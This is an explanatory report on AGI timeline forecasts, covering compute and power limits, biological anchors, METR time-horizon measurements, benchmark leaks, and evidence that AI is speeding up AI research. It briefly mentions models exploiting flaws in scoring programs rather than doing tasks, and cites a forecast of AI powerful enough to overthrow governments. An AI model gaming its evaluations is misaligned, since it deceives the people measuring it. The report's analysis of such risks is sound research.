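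In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers, a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, accepts that scaling laws hold but argues that improvements in chips are coming to an end for physical reasons. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the efficiency of moving data between a chip's memory and the parts that calculate improves much more slowly. In his view, graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most models, reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and calculating with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Steady progress requires exponentially more resources, which better chips used to offset. Without better chips, he wrote in December 2025, the industry had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

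Epoch AI's measurements fit part of this account. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, so gains do arrive in bursts. But this doubling came well after the supposed peak in 2018. Dettmers's argument that no further burst will follow is a prediction about engineering, since he gives no physical law that would prevent improvement beyond today's chips.

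Dan Fu, a researcher at Together AI, replies in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* that developers leave most of their hardware's capacity unused. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and models often use less than 10% when answering users. Perfect use would therefore give at most a fivefold gain in training, which equals only one year of growth at the recent rate.

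The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. For training runs to keep growing fivefold a year, they have to use double the share of new chips each year or run for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely. There is still some room to grow, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

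Money may be a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, and finds that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI also reports Greg Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling each year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and about $4 trillion in 2030, more than 3% of the world's current economic output. Investors might pay $450 billion if revenue kept rising quickly, but spending $4 trillion is hard to imagine unless AI were already doing a large part of the world's work.

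### Power and construction

The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. In a joint study, Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest training runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The consultancy Gartner has reported that access to power, rather than chips, may hold AI back by 2030, according to *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026). *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) describes an industry forum in October 2026 where research firms also cited slow construction, immature technology and pressure on funding as obstacles.

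Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI puts the usual time for a very large site at one to three years. In an older analysis, Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028. Builders have so far moved faster than some forecasts assumed, but a company that needs two years to build still has to commit the money before it knows how much the previous generation of models can earn.

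### Data

At 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal amount of training text grows with the square root of compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that GPT-4.5's training run used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would need about 30 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion, many times what Meta used for Llama 3. The formula assumes that the model sees each piece of text only once.

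Developers can repeat text, buy private data or have models write new training material. Belova and colleagues warn that models trained carelessly on the output of other models can degrade. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human text because the model produces its own attempts, but it still needs problems whose answers can be marked reliably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ratio of 20 to 1 is best only for a fixed training budget. Companies often train smaller models on far more text because they are cheaper to run, which uses up the supply of text faster.

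### How long the growth can last

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. Power would be the first obstacle to larger runs, followed by chip manufacturing. Epoch AI's September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, found that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue until 2030. It named investor sentiment, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown, and automated research as a possible cause of acceleration. Its November 2026 update still projects that the main trends will continue through 2030.

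These estimates are not fully consistent. If training compute had reached 3 × 10²⁶ operations by late 2024 and kept growing fivefold a year, it would pass 2 × 10²⁹ in late 2028. So either the 2024 estimate was too cautious or growth will have to slow before 2030.

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, as companies reach the limit of what they can fund and run out of natural text. At that pace, an increase as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. Better algorithms could still lead to AGI during the slowdown, but the wait could be long if the current expansion doesn't produce it. This gives forecasters a reason to put more probability on AGI arriving in the next few years than in the same number of years in the 2030s.

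### Biological anchors

Scaling laws don't show how much compute AGI would need. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate it by comparison with biology. Her report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, concerned "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method had four steps:

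1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
2. Reduce that amount over time as algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
3. Project how much compute the largest buyer could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on one training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to about 1% of the US economy.
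4. Find the probability, for each year, that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

The first step starts from the biological anchors. The lowest comes from one human upbringing. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years or so. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is an estimate of all the computation our ancestors' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Cotra's other four anchors lie between these and combine the size of the brain or the genome with assumptions about how much training a neural network needs. She gave each anchor a weight and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

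The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the answer depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, objected in 2021 that machines use computation so differently from brains that the biological figures are almost uninformative. The lowest anchor, to which Cotra gave little weight, has already failed if we take it literally. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twenty times the anchor's figure for a human upbringing, but GPT-4 was not transformative in her sense.

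In August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040. She had lowered the bar to AI that could automate research and development. She also now thought that training on short tasks might be enough, which would need much less compute. Some abilities had also arrived sooner than she expected.

The report's growth assumptions have since proved too slow as well. It assumed that spending on training would rise about 1.4-fold a year, but the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. It also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every two to three years. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that, for language models, this was happening about every eight months.

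Suppose transformative AI needs ten million times more effective compute than developers have now, counting both larger training runs and better algorithms. On Cotra's 2020 assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so reaching that level would take 18 years. At the recent rates, it grows about 14-fold a year and would take six years, if companies can keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for that long.

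## Benchmark trends and the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters who rely on compute have to assume how much of it AGI will need. Others avoid that assumption by measuring what models can do and projecting the measurements forward. Many use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It rates a model by how long a human expert needs to do the tasks the model can complete.

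### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Examples include writing a function and training a program to sort data into categories. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result.

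METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (√(1 × 4)).

The AI model gets the same instructions and a set of tools, and attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work.

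METR next fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the probability of success and t is the task's length. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%.

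Suppose t is in minutes, α is 4.8 and β is 0.6. The right side is 0 when log₂ t is 8, so the 50% horizon is 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. It is 1.39 when log₂ t is about 5.7, so the 80% horizon is 52 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to the gap between the two horizons. A model that completes half of four-hour tasks may still fail one in five tasks that take just under an hour.

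Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the line rises by 1.86 doublings a year, the doubling time is 365 / 1.86, or 196 days.

### The measurements and their margins of error

Kwa and his co-authors found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

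GPT-4 has a 50% horizon of about four minutes on the new tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has one of 5 hours 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has one of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the model had nearly reached the limit of what the test can measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest.

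In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks, but the human completion times for most of them were again estimates.

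The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects all horizons equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, which ErnestScribbler could not test. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

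People also misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish a task several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, and is not 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

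The human times come from people new to the project. An employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so METR advises comparing models with a new hire or a freelancer.

### From three hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, based on a full-time year of 2,000 hours. The 80% horizon has to grow about 54-fold to go from 3 hours 6 minutes to one working month, which takes about 5.8 doublings (log₂ 54).

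The date depends on the doubling time. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Eli Lifland at 4.5. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so the table applies the same rates to the 80% horizon, starting in May 2026.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | METR's trend since 2024 | 17 | October 2027 |
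| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate | 23 | April 2028 |
| 4.5 months | Lifland's estimate | 26 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 40 | September 2029 |

An error in the starting point matters less than the choice of doubling rate. If the true horizon in May was 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, AI would reach a one-working-month horizon 1.2 doublings later, or about five months later if the horizon doubles every four months. The same arithmetic puts an eight-hour horizon in October 2026 at the four-month rate and in February 2027 at the seven-month rate, whereas the median expert on the LEAP panel expected it in 2030.

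These dates are for month-long software tasks of the kind METR uses, and they could be too early even for those. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. A developer that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by moving compute from other uses, but once the share reaches half, it can increase the amount only about as fast as its total compute grows. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI may not hold for tasks longer than those in METR's set.

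Ordinary work may also be much harder than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with OpenAI and Google data on how their models handle real internal work. At 80% success, horizons based on the benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, the extrapolation would need five more doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would add more time.

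Naam's comparison has weaknesses, though. METR had not measured these models, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on other tests. Some of the work may also have been impossible as requested, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the model in the earlier example, that would cut the measured 80% horizon from 52 minutes to about 10. Impossible requests could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

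The extrapolation could also give too late a date, because the doubling time may keep shrinking. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a working month after about 18 months instead of 23. At that rate, it passes every finite length within 40 months. This is conceivable, since a system that could handle a project of any length would have no finite horizon. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches a working month after about 29 months.

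A company may not need a model with a month-long time horizon to automate a month of work. METR's tasks are meant to be hard to split up, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Many month-long jobs can be split into shorter pieces that a model could already handle, although someone has to plan the split and combine the results.

Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough to replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of the method and doubt that any finite horizon would necessarily be enough. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo had lowered the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one, which AI would reach about six months sooner if the horizon doubles every four months. The group now also bases forecasts on how much AI speeds up programmers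 and on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods give similar dates.

### FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and the capability index

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved. By Todd's figures, the share of FrontierMath problems that the best model got wrong fell tenfold, from 60% to 6%, in the nine months to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that require little specialist knowledge but in which a system has to work out the rules for itself.

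Scores this high leave almost no room to measure further progress. Researchers can switch to a harder benchmark, but 30% on the new one may reflect more ability than 90% on the old one. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by combining many benchmarks on one scale. Like METR's curve, it uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for exams that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. If some models take both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI can then compare a model that took only the old benchmark with one that took only the new one.

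However, Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index has no natural unit. A rise of 14 points, the yearly gain since reasoning models arrived, does not correspond to any particular job or length of task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of the index still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

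The index helps to check whether progress sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the index has risen about twice as fast since early that year, while METR's time horizons went from roughly tripling each year to growing about tenfold each year. The two measures use different tests, so a quirk of METR's tasks is unlikely to explain the whole change.

The faster growth since 2024 may partly reflect how difficulty varies with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this range in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour the following February. The choice of tasks also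 affects the measured trend. When METR changed its task set, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

But growth stayed fast after models had left the easy range. The time horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about twelve hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 3.3 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its confidence interval, the doubling time was about five months, still shorter than the long-run seven months.

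### Leaked answers, flawed tests and tuning

All of these trends show progress only if higher scores reflect greater ability. Landgrebe and Smith argue that they often do not, and their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the SWE-bench programming problems that people had checked for quality. The best systems were scoring near 80% when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark.

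OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently. It found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct fixes. It also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. The problems came from public code, so the answers were probably in the models' training data.

The 59.4% figure covers only problems OpenAI picked because the model had trouble with them, and it amounts to 82 flawed problems out of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could fairly pass any of those, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only slightly above the best systems. The flawed tests lowered the models' scores and the leaked answers raised them. That is a good reason to drop the benchmark, but we cannot tell from it whether the models were better or worse at programming than their scores suggested.

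SWE-bench Pro includes private commercial code to help prevent leaks into training data. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while similar models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder by design, so leaks account for only some of the difference.

Multiple-choice exams have similar problems. Landgrebe and Smith cite work by Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked models to supply it. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies that found no method reliably detects every kind of leak.

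Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing any answers. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous replies they prefer. Singh and colleagues, whom Landgrebe and Smith quote, found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, and chance shifts each one's rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 15 points above their true level. Landgrebe and Smith see this practice as a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure stops being good once it becomes a target".

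### Private tests and unsolved problems

These faults cast more doubt on the level of a score than on a long trend. A leak raises scores when the answers enter the training data, but it cannot keep raising them year after year unless the leaks grow or researchers keep adding tests that leak too. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and it tests openly available models only through computing providers that promise not to retain the data. Memorized answers are therefore a poor explanation for the growth in time horizons, though developers may still train their models on very similar tasks.

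Solutions to open problems, such as the AI-generated proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, are better evidence against memorization because no published solution existed to copy. But companies choose which successes to announce, so a few remarkable proofs show the best a system can do rather than how often it succeeds. Testing systems on a fixed list of unsolved problems would reveal their failures too, and Epoch AI now runs a FrontierMath benchmark of this kind.

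Neither reply addresses how researchers choose tasks. A benchmark is much cheaper to run if a program can mark the answers, so benchmarks tend to leave out work whose quality is a matter of judgment. Reinforcement learning also favours tasks that a program can mark, so models may improve fastest on the work that benchmarks measure. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

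METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

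Models have improved at this work too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how quickly models will get better at them.

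## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasters who extend a trend line through benchmark scores assume that AI developers will keep working at about the same speed. If AI makes those developers faster, scores will rise above the line, by more each year. Suppose a milestone is ten years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles now and then holds steady, developers will reach it in five years. If the pace instead doubles at the end of every year, they will make one year's worth of progress in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, and reach the milestone after about 3.4 years.

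Forecasters with short timelines care more about the speed of AI research than about any one model's benchmark score, because that speed affects every later model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased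 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The result also depends on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate.

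When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, and METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to messier work.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks other factors helped in late 2025. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, so the estimate mainly reflects people working faster with AI. However, Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" of more independent contributions.

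Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

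METR does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic had also reported a speed-up from AI earlier, describing it in its public risk report that August as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

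Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company has already crossed that threshold.

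### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than that, as Cotra explains.

Her argument uses effective compute, a single measure that combines larger training runs and better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the increase between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the earlier model's compute, without changing its algorithms, to match the later model. If the later model used twice as much compute, and its algorithms needed half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold.

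If algorithms and training compute normally each contribute one unit of this growth per year, the total is two units. To double it to four while compute still adds one, algorithms have to add three, which means algorithmic progress must triple. Cotra estimates a multiplier of 2.5 to 3 for algorithmic progress on reasonable assumptions, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

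Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(L × C),

where L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments. If C does not change, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold. She compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than a team of ten.

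Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure but only weakly confirms it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing, and partly because people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but companies also spend compute on research experiments. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With fixed compute, a 2.5-fold speed-up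 in algorithmic progress requires about 5.3 times the labour. If compute for experiments grows in step with labour, the same speed-up requires only 2.5 times as much of each.

One could still call AI the cause, since it gave Anthropic the reason to run more experiments. But the distinction between AI labour and additional experiments matters for forecasts, because better software can multiply AI labour within months, while more experiments need more chips, whose supply grows more slowly.

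### The companies' own measurements

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures on how much research their systems do. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI estimates its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work.

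According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. In a November post, OpenAI put the figure for March at 23%. Results ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is fast, but researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The percentage understates the improvement if researchers assign harder work as they come to trust the agents, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail. The 46% is also well below what benchmarks would suggest, since METR's latest tests put the time horizon of leading models at about a working week.

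OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind such figures because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A discussion under a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, illustrates the problem with a simple example. If researchers spend half their time writing code, and the other half is work that no amount of code can replace, then free and instant coding can at most double their output. If a company's staff produce far more than twice as much code, either code can replace some of the other work or much of the extra code adds little.

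Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI. By this measure, Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, the same kind of system that did the work.

The 26% figure alone could not account for a doubling in speed. Even if that part of the work took no time, and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). For METR's estimate to be right, Claude must also save people a lot of time on the work they still lead.

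Judgment about which experiments to run is harder to measure than code. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests it with eight open-ended problems typical of research at leading AI companies. A model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them. The coding agent is the same in every test, so a model cannot score better just by being a better programmer. Each attempt stops after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

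The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 43% of the experimental compute to reach the same score. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

However, progress measured by final score did not accelerate. One possible reason is that extra compute adds less and less to a score near the top. If an expert would have to double their compute to gain one more point, a model that gains that point looks twice as efficient. The result is good evidence that a model can match strong researchers on a given problem, but weaker evidence that progress in this skill has sped up.

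Sherburn's test also gave every model its research problem, and choosing a problem worth solving is another part of research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be ten points off by luck, but Fable 5 was 17 points below the human estimate.

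### The AI Futures Project's revised forecasts

On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier, and METR's assessment was the largest single reason. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. METR's index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and adding 80% of that 0.9 increase to 1 gives 1.72. The result depends heavily on the choice of data, since the 1.4-fold estimate for all developers would give only about 1.3.

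Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, Kokotajlo's, had given a chance of under 4% that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues considered whether some of the model's parameter values or its structure were wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. One method reuses the old model, which produces many possible futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities. They discarded most of these futures, keeping only those in which AI speeds up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026, and took the median arrival date among those that remained. The other methods mostly extend a single trend.

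| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up gained per point on the capability index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation of research tasks continues on trend | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
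| The speed-up that staff report from AI keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the earliest partly because the surviving futures usually start with better AI research taste, about equal to that of a median human researcher in September 2026. They also allow for further automation, which the simple trends do not. When Lifland and colleagues also required the futures to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later.

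Based on these results, the group forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

The dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because most of the methods depend on measurements from Anthropic, and some rely on its staff's own reports. An error in that data would shift several dates at once. Filtering a model that failed its latest test is also risky, because the filter keeps only futures that were unlikely under the model. If the model leaves out the real cause of the speed-up, those futures may be a poor guide to what happens next. Still, the simple trends do not depend on the old model, and they also point to 2027 or 2028.

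People outside the group have reached similar conclusions. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. A short timeline can therefore rest on AI's ability to do AI research alone, even if today's models are poor at many other jobs.

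### When a feedback loop runs away

AI that speeds up research can cause an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even though the next one is usually harder to find.

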